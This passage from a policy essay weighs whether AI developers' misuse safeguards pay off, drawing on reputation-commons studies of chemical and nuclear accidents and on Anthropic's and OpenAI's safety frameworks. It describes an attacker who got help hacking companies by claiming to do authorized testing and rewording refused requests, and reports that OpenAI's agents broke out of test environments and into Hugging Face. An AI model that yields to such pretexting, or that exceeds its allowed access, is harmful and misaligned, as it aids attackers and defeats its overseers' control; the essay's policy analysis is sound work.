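A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a small model on answers from its own closed model, leaving the exploits out of one copy's training set, and comparing how well the copies attack software. If they did equally well, blocking exploits would do little to slow rivals.

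Biology scores can also test the distillation hypothesis. Fable's classifiers blocked most biology research when Kimi K3 came out, so a model distilled from Fable by then should be weaker at biology than its general ability would suggest. In August, Anthropic loosened most of those blocks, but not the ones on virology, so models trained on Fable's answers since then should have improved more at ordinary biology than at virology. If their virology scores rose just as fast, the hypothesis would look much weaker.

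### The case that restriction only delays

SecureBio judges that closed safeguards "offer little practical security" once capable, permissive open models are available. In the hospital example, this judgment fits the months after June but not the months before.

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks they should concentrate on securing government and private systems instead of demanding stronger guardrails or banning exports of frontier models.

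One of Uren's examples suggests that safeguards can fail even before an open model catches up. A young man in Ethiopia used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, telling the models that he was doing authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got help by rewording the request. Uren argues that the wording of a request doesn't show who is asking, which is the problem that verified access is meant to solve. He doesn't conclude that safeguards never work.

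Uren and Toner want much of the same work done but disagree about whether it is worth slowing the spread of dangerous models in the meantime. Uren describes the work as "a heavy lift", which seems to me a reason to want more time for it.

A stronger objection is that restrictions may hurt defenders. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders worse off. His main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, during which the company turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails on leading Western models blocked its requests.

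A safeguard could increase harm if it also blocks defenders. In the hospital example, suppose it also blocks hospital security staff, so that they repair only a quarter of the weak systems by June instead of half. If the attackers are patient, harm over the year is $360 million with the safeguard and $340 million without it. If they give up on the attacks they missed, the safeguard still reduces harm a lot, to $210 million.

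Early access for defenders is supposed to prevent this, but so far it reaches few of them. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, when it had given access to about 200. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because a software maker that fixes its product protects all its customers. But an organization under attack can't wait for an AI developer to check its credentials.

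Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web. He thinks attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model. But if defenders lost access to open models, attackers who had already downloaded them would still have them.

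Alexander doubts that people will use such a window to prepare. He thinks the public resents the cost of preparing for a disaster, then overreacts once a small one happens, so he wouldn't put political effort into restricting open models now. He expects hacking or a minor biological attack to cause enough alarm that governments will act before anything much worse happens. He admits that AI could improve so fast that no small biological attack comes before a very large one. That is a big risk to accept, because a later ban can't undo an epidemic.

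### Novices, criminal groups and states

Novices should find it hardest to replace a guarded frontier model, since they need the most help and are worst at noticing bad advice. But the substitutes are probably already good enough for routine hacking. Uren thinks the man in Ethiopia could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer. Biological weapons are different, because a novice still has to succeed in a laboratory. Alexander points out that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorist incidents is zero. A safeguard may matter most for the rare novice who would have come close to succeeding.

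Criminal groups switch tools readily, but switching slows them down. Since 2024, Operation Endgame, an international police effort, has shut down networks that criminals use to spread malicious software. According to Uren, one such tool, Bumblebee, went down in May 2024 and was back by October, while two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Some criminals moved to a rival tool called Rhadamanthys until police disrupted it too in November 2025. They had to rework their attacks each time, and they became more suspicious of one another. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, which never ends but still keeps the grass short. Safeguards on successive frontier models may affect criminals in a similar way, though downloading another model is easier than rebuilding a criminal network.

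States have the least need for a model with safeguards. They can hire experts, train or adapt their own models, and try to steal the weights of closed ones. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese government hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government bodies in another Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it has an interest in stressing such threats, and it doesn't say which models the hackers used. If they used an open or homemade model, no American developer's safeguard could have stopped them. By contrast, fixing a flaw in a system protects it from states as well as novices, if its owner installs the fix.

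## Does a disaster at one developer cost its rivals too?

Even a developer that can't stop attackers by itself may have a selfish reason to want its rivals to have good safeguards, because a disaster at one AI company could hurt all of them. If investigators traced an epidemic to any company's model, governments might tighten the rules for every developer, and customers might lose trust in AI generally. Anyone who argues that developers spend too little on safeguards would then be underestimating how much developers stand to lose. Anthropic has made part of this point in warning its investors about incidents at other developers.

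### How companies come to share a reputation

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this kind of shared fate a reputation commons. A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an industry has a reputation commons when outsiders can't judge its companies separately. If everyone could see exactly how safe each company was, an accident at one wouldn't change what they thought of the others.

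Outsiders may also punish a whole industry because they can't tell who is guilty. When the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Similarly, news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those from companies with no contamination.

Executives in other industries have recognized that one firm's disaster can hurt its rivals. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a manager at Amoco, another oil company, complained that his firm would "have to live with the sins of our brothers". After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a leader of the American nuclear industry said that each licensed operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the industry is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

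### When a rival's accident is good for business

A rival's accident can also bring a company new customers. Economists call this a competitive gain, and they call damage that spreads to rivals contagion. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of American breweries that found both. When one state banned alcohol, more breweries opened in neighboring states. But bans in too many neighboring states reduced the number of local breweries, because brewing itself had started to look illegitimate.

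A disaster at one company can lower its rivals' share prices or raise them. According to Barnett and King, a drug recall by one company lowered the shares of 50 rivals by 1%, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. But other oil companies' shares rose after the Exxon Valdez spill, Heflin and Wallace report in *The BP Oil Spill*.

Suppose four AI developers, A, B, C and D, each earn $10 billion a year, and an attacker uses D's model to cause a disaster. D loses customers worth $3 billion a year, while new rules and lost trust cost A, B and C $500 million a year each. If D's former customers stop using AI, A is $500 million a year worse off. If half of them move to A, B and C in equal numbers, each gains $500 million and breaks even. If more than half move, A earns more than before the disaster. A's financial stake in D's safety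 therefore depends heavily on where D's customers would go.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that shares in other chemical companies fell significantly, but less at companies that had already told investors more about their environmental affairs.

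Barnett and King studied how Bhopal changed the way investors saw ordinary accidents. For 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, they compared how the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations moved over the following five days with the movement expected from the overall market. The table shows how much an average accident cost other companies in the same part of the industry.

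| Period | Fall in other companies' shares |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to 1989 | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000 | Negligible |

Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4%. So in the years just after Bhopal, a company may have lost almost as much from a competitor's accident as from its own.

These are small accidents, typically with three or four injured employees. Barnett and King left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Their model explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices. They don't claim that losses of this size were enough to make companies act, and they think fear of larger accidents was part of companies' motive. Studies disagree about whether accidents always hurt the company responsible. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* cites two that found significant losses after pollution accidents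 and one, covering 14 accidents in the oil and power industries, that did not.

The contagion disappeared after the industry's trade association started a program called Responsible Care. It made companies open their plants to visitors and talk to nearby communities about risks, and it coordinated help after accidents. The association also spent millions on advertising. But studies cited by Barnett and King found that members of the program didn't cut their pollution any faster than nonmembers. The industry seems to have repaired its reputation by reassuring people, without necessarily becoming much safer. AI developers who fear a shared disgrace could likewise spend money on public relations and do little to stop attackers.

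*The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (2024) is more favorable to the reply. After a high-profile environmental lawsuit against an industry leader, similar companies released fewer chemicals than a comparison group did. Their financial performance also got worse, probably because reducing pollution cost money. Fear of similar lawsuits can apparently make companies pay for real improvements.

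### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, noted that companies had since cancelled several proposed plants and that safety rules had tightened. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since the accident.

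Investors distinguished between companies to some extent. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, accidents, gives the results that Bowen and colleagues found five weeks after the accident:

| Group of electricity companies | Average fall in share price |
|---|---|
| All 83 companies | 4% |
| At least 20% of capacity from nuclear power | 6.6% |
| Reactors from the builder of Three Mile Island | 6.9% |

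*More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* questions the method behind these numbers, so the exact percentages may be off. But the pattern is plausible, since the companies most like the one at fault lost the most. Aktar found that companies already in trouble with the nuclear regulator, and those with reactors near cities, also lost more.

Something similar happened after an explosion on a drilling rig leased by BP caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Heflin and Wallace found a fall in the share prices of companies that drilled offshore in American waters, but not across the oil and gas industry as a whole. The government had stopped issuing new deepwater permits for six months and suspended work on 33 exploratory wells. As after Bhopal, companies that had disclosed more about their environmental risks lost less.

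If AI follows this pattern, a disaster involving a chatbot would hurt companies that sell similar chatbots more than it would hurt a company that makes software for reading X-rays. The leading developers sell very similar products, so contagion between them could be strong. A developer that had published detailed evidence about its safeguards might lose less. This would give the developer a good reason to improve and describe its own safeguards, but a weaker reason to worry about its rivals' safeguards.

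### What happened in 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and other companies followed with similar disclosures, and in September OpenAI said that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites. These incidents are the best available test of whether outsiders punish one AI company or all of them. They differ from a mass-casualty attack because the developers' own systems misbehaved by accident, without an outside attacker asking for help, and the break-ins did far less harm.

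**Regulators** have investigated several developers together and sued one alone. In September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has since demanded documents from those two about security incidents and safeguards, and plans to send demands to other AI companies later. The day before that report, eight state attorneys general sued only OpenAI, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws.

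The FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence for a shared reputation than it seems. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person who says the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also had incidents of its own to answer for, so the inquiry doesn't show that it is being punished for what OpenAI did. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

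Lawmaking has been much less strict than it was after Three Mile Island. When President Trump met AI executives at the White House in late September, the companies signed a voluntary pledge to set up safety systems against risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The meeting led to no new regulation. Trump had said the week before that he would "only encourage AI".

The public distrusts AI companies in general. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted seven technology executives to expand the use of AI responsibly. More than three quarters distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). So OpenAI, the company behind the Hugging Face attack, did no worse than its more safety-conscious rival. Common Dreams'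 *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust* (2026) reports that over two thirds also distrusted the heads of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Nvidia, which makes chips.

This is consistent with a reputation commons, but the distrust may have little to do with the incidents. The survey covered only young people and can't show whether they trusted these executives more in June. Amodei says the causes of the public's distrust go back decades. A separate Pew survey found that more than half of Americans are now more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

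Other polls show that people want restrictions but don't necessarily want to give up the products. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of September 30 in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Yet 50% said AI was good for them personally, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. Most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI companies, though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Those firms still have plenty of customers, so a bad reputation doesn't have to mean lost sales.

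Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI by moving to its main rival, Anthropic. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, thezvi partly blamed a strong new model from OpenAI. If he is right, at least some customers moved toward the company that had just admitted to the most serious incident. The slowdown could in theory also reflect lost trust in all AI companies, but Anthropic was still growing fast, and thezvi's explanations are simpler.

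**Investors'** reactions are harder to measure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, so nobody can repeat the Bhopal and Three Mile Island studies on them. Anthropic was confident enough in October to file for a public sale of its shares.

The 2026 incidents brought the industry more scrutiny but no clear loss of business. A mass-casualty attack could have a much bigger effect. Quinnipiac found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, so they might react more strongly to misuse than to these accidents. But an attack, unlike an accident, would give them someone besides the developer to blame.

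### What a larger stake changes

In the example with four developers, the $400 million of expected harm came from a 1% yearly chance of a $40 billion disaster, and A bore 5% of it. For a joint purchase of safeguards to pay, A had to bear more than 12.5%. Contagion could easily raise A's share above that. If A is worth $500 billion and a disaster involving any model cuts its value by 4%, as Three Mile Island did to the average electricity company, A loses another $20 billion, which is half of the harm and brings its share to 55%.

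This is a strong point for the reply. If attackers couldn't switch developers, buying the safeguard alone would save A $220 million a year, more than its $50 million cost. But if 90% of blocked attackers get equal help elsewhere, it would save A only $22 million, so A still wouldn't buy it. At that rate of switching, A's own losses would have to exceed 125% of the harm for the safeguard to be worth buying alone. Fear of contagion can therefore solve the small-share problem without solving the switching problem.

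Fear of a shared punishment can also make cooperation easier. In the earlier example with A, B and an open model, B left the work to A when each unit of help denied to attackers was worth $750,000 to B, but joined in when it was worth $2 million. Such fear could raise the value that far. The two companies would then only need to trust each other, though building that trust is a separate problem. Nuclear operators dealt with it after Three Mile Island by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants.

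A smaller stake leaves room for free-riding, because a good industry reputation is itself a public good that benefits even developers that did nothing to earn it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free-riding among the main challenges for industry self-regulation, since the costs of failure often fall on the whole industry. Responsible Care had this problem. Barnett and King found that chemical companies outside the program gained as much protection from others' accidents as members did.

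A company's loss also depends on its size. A developer worth $500 billion would lose $20 billion in the example, but a start-up worth $2 billion would lose only $80 million, even if attackers used its model most. The companies that would lose the least from a disaster may be the ones whose safeguards need the most work.

### Developers beyond the reach of the same punishment

The reply is weakest for developers that publish weights or answer to other governments. American regulators can demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have much less power over Moonshot or Z.ai, and they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a disaster led to strict American rules, Chinese developers might gain customers, because more users would probably turn to an open model from China, as Hugging Face did in July.

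Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai may still care about safety. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work. China's government could also punish a Chinese developer after a disaster, and foreign customers might avoid the developer's models. But the threat of American regulation does little to make Moonshot or Z.ai careful.

A disaster that began with a Chinese model could still hurt American developers. When a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, American electricity companies lost value, although most American reactors used a different and supposedly safer design. Those companies had no way of making the Soviet reactor safer. Similarly, an American developer could do little to prevent losses from a disaster involving a Chinese model, except support defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses.

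A disaster at one developer could also benefit its rivals. If the disaster involved an open-weight model and governments responded by restricting open models, closed developers would face less competition. They might gain overall, like the oil companies whose shares rose after the Exxon Valdez spill.

### The wish not to be the model named

The company whose model an attacker used will probably suffer the most, so each developer has a private reason to push attackers toward its rivals, as iron bars on a house's windows push burglars toward the neighbors.

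The strength of contagion affects how tempting this is. The earlier example divided A's 5% share into 4% from being the company to blame and 1% from damage to the whole industry. With 90% of blocked attackers switching, A gained $16.4 million a year from refusing them. If blame accounted for 1% and shared damage for 4%, A would gain $5.6 million a year, with $4 million from avoiding blame and $1.6 million from reducing shared damage.

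A stronger shared reputation therefore gives A less reason to install a safeguard alone. If a disaster involving B's model would hurt A almost as much as one involving its own, A gains little by pushing attackers toward B. A would gain $20 million in both cases if all four companies installed safeguards. A developer that mainly fears blame will tend to spend on making its own models refuse, while one that mainly fears harm from a rival's disaster should want an industry agreement.

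The chemical industry gives a rough idea of how much the balance can change. An average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share value, and cost other chemical companies about 0.3% before the Bhopal disaster and 1.1% just after it. If the 1.4% held in both periods, having an accident happen at a competitor instead would have saved a company about 1.1 percentage points before Bhopal but only 0.3 afterward. AI hasn't had a comparable disaster, so the wish to avoid blame may currently be the stronger motive.

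Fear of blame may also discourage record-keeping, because investigators can trace an attack to a closed model more easily if the developer has kept the attacker's conversations. A developer that cared only about its own reputation might prefer not to know what its users were doing. Anthropic, by contrast, adopted a 30-day retention rule even though customers objected.

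## Have developers let rivals' safeguards set their own?

If most blocked attackers can get equal help elsewhere, a developer gains little by guarding its model much better than its rivals guard theirs. The argument implies that developers will relax their safeguards when rivals have weak ones, or at least won't be the only ones to pay for expensive safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rivals' behavior into their safety frameworks, but neither appears to have weakened an existing safeguard because a rival's was worse. This prediction fits the evidence better for safeguards they haven't built yet.

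### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, describes it as the first framework of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic implied that it would stop training and releasing more capable models if the safeguards weren't ready.

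The 2023 version included a narrow exception under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defense.

Version 2, from October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor or close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

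Rivals became the main reason for the policy's structure in version 3, from February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, keeps that structure. Anthropic justifies it as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from acting together but nobody gains enough by acting alone. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

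This is a different worry from attackers switching models. A developer that refuses dangerous questions can still compete at the frontier, so Anthropic's reasoning mainly applies to measures that would slow a developer down, such as a pause or extreme security for model weights. When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed its existing biological and chemical protections alone and "at reasonable costs", but that it might not manage this with later ones.

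Anthropic's policy now separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer implies a promise to pause, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security for model weights. The commitment applies even if a rival's safeguards are weak.

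For the novel weapons covered by its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, and security would roughly meet RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, so its own plan and its advice to the industry differ most where an attack could do the most damage.

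Cyberattacks are not one of the policy's categories, so Anthropic could loosen the strict cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 without breaking the policy.

### The promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which rivals' behavior would change what Anthropic does:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
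| Every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any of its models has reached this level, so only the promise in the last row can affect its current misuse safeguards. Under that promise, a rival's better classifiers could lead Anthropic to improve its own, but the policy gives it no reason to weaken its biological protections if a rival's classifiers are worse.

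The promise in the middle row would help Anthropic and its rivals reach the good equilibrium in the game between developers A and B, where each installs a safeguard if it expects the other to. But if every company promised only to match the others, they could all wait for another to start. Each would also need to know what the others were doing, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

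Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, the company started with strong planned safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic can't find out how careful its rivals are, it is now left with the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger ones.

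### GovAI's criticism and Karnofsky's defense

Williams and Freund worry that dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work would have sent a costly signal of danger. They expect much less reaction to a published report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and goes ahead anyway. Other companies might also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reporting.

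They also think Anthropic doesn't follow its own logic far enough. If the main problem is collective action, they say, it should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

Their view became more positive after they studied the policy more closely. The old promise had an escape clause, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do.

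Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a post under his own name. He argues that the old policy made it harder to assess risk honestly, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered requirements the company couldn't meet. He saw no way to protect the weights from governments within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models almost as severely.

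Karnofsky also thinks that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He doesn't accept that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some that are not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. Such a company is like developer B in the earlier example, which stays at 95 units whatever anyone else does. Reassuring it would achieve nothing, and only outside pressure could change its behavior. Karnofsky doesn't name these companies, so his claim is hard to check.

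His defense is fairly convincing about long pauses, but it doesn't justify weak safeguards against misuse. A company can refuse to help with weapons without stopping its research. If it could afford better classifiers for novel weapons but not the security to stop foreign spies, it could promise only the classifiers.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company could adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would first have to meet four conditions:

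- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has released an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove, because almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective than that.

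The condition about overall risk therefore matters most. In the earlier example with an open model at 70 units, A could relax a very strong safeguard to 0.3 without giving an attacker more help than he could already get, so A might meet the condition. But A would still risk helping novices who can't use the open model.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause, though it may have had grounds to consider it. The best open-weight models are probably more capable in general than the first model OpenAI rated High in biology, and they have much weaker safeguards. A skeptic could reply that nobody has rigorously confirmed that any of them meets OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI has kept applying the High rating to its new models and hasn't publicly cited Chinese models as a reason to require weaker safeguards.

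Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. One factor it considers is the risk that other companies' dangerous models already create, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't attach the four conditions to this step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI more willing to release a model. OpenAI might not announce this, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

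The clause may also change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first set out in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, without conditions like OpenAI's. It said that some protections do much less for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on what others did. This is close to the weakest-link argument.

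Meta's framework from the same month let rivals influence the danger rating itself. Its highest risk category was for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If another available model already made the same attack possible, Meta could reasonably conclude that its own model didn't belong there. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be impossible with existing tools, but OpenAI suggests tools from 2021 as an example baseline, so later releases by rivals don't have to change the comparison.

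### How small steps add up

The gpt-oss case raised the problem that many small marginal risks can add up to a large risk. People call this the marginal-risk ratchet, after a tool that turns in only one direction.

Suppose the best available model gives an attacker 100 units of help. A developer releases a model that gives 105 and points out that it adds only 5%. The next developer compares its own model with the one at 105, adds another 5%, and so on:

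| Release | Help available to attackers | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

After ten releases, attackers can get about 63% more help, although no release added more than 5%. The total is more than 50% because each increase applies to a higher level than the one before. If the developers had agreed never to exceed the starting level by more than 20%, the fourth release would have broken the agreement.

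A single developer can do little about this. If one of the ten held back its model and the other nine still added 5% each to whatever was available, the total increase would be 55% instead of 63%, a smaller reduction than an agreement could achieve. If a rival would have released an equally capable model a week later, holding back would achieve almost nothing.

A rival's recent release of a similar model can't lower the rating a developer gives its own model's abilities if the developer measures them against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023.

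But the ratchet can still affect the choice of safeguards once a model has the rating. OpenAI's adjustment clause compares its safeguards with a rival's current ones. If a rival's model has already raised the risk, OpenAI can relax its safeguards somewhat without adding much risk, and the new level then becomes normal.

Anthropic has made such reasoning more visible without limiting it. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish an analysis of its rivals, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. If this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic also promises to say when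 a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing danger. Readers could then add up these small increases in risk, but the policy sets no limit on the total.

### Safeguards that developers adopted alone

The best evidence against the prediction is that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on its own in May 2025, without strong evidence that its model was dangerous. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, and a laboratory trial it later supported was also inconclusive. It added the classifiers as a precaution, when they were still expensive to run and often blocked specialists by mistake.

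Anthropic says that several companies have since introduced classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. It calls this a "race to the top". The claim makes Anthropic look good, and the rivals might have taken these steps anyway. But if rivals copy a developer's safeguards, the developer gains much more than it would from blocking attackers on its own models alone, because those attackers have fewer alternatives. The four-developer example left out this benefit.

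Anthropic has continued to spend on these protections. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching the combined ability of everyone in its rewards program to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, and Williams and Freund criticize the new policy for this same weakness.

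Developers don't seem to be following one another's safeguards closely. If they were, the safeguards should also become more alike, but SecureBio's tests found huge differences in how often models refuse dangerous biology questions, and two rival models became less strict while Gemini became stricter.

Competition has probably affected safeguards more through customers than through rivals' safeguards. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology blocks and its data retention rule for legitimate users, and it did not argue in either case that attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Competition on speed may matter too. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company can shorten its reviews without using any clause about rivals, and outsiders are less likely to notice this than a change in a published policy.

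OpenAI has also accepted delays and expense without waiting for others. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a decision that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes as having "a real competitive cost". The company says it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and says its new safety requirements slow its releases. New monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

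These measures are weaker evidence about misuse, though, because OpenAI took them mainly to control its own models after they broke out of their test environments. A company gains a lot by preventing such breakouts, since it is publicly known whose agents broke into Hugging Face. A biological attack would be much harder to trace to one company.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same essay, he recommended that all developers wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rule concerns AI systems that improve themselves, so it isn't direct evidence about spending on misuse safeguards. But it fits the free-rider argument's prediction that developers acting alone will do something useful,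 but less than they would want from everybody.

### Why would a developer go first?

Expected regulation could explain some of the spending. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and a company that already has safeguards can meet new rules more easily. OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework for specific legal obligations, and Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would influence such laws. But these rules mostly require companies to publish and follow a framework, and a company can still choose a weak one. Anthropic dropped its implied pause after governments had begun requiring frameworks, so the laws don't seem to have stopped it from promising less.

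Fear of liability gives developers a reason to refuse dangerous requests, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to store a month of conversations that could help investigators trace an attack to its model.

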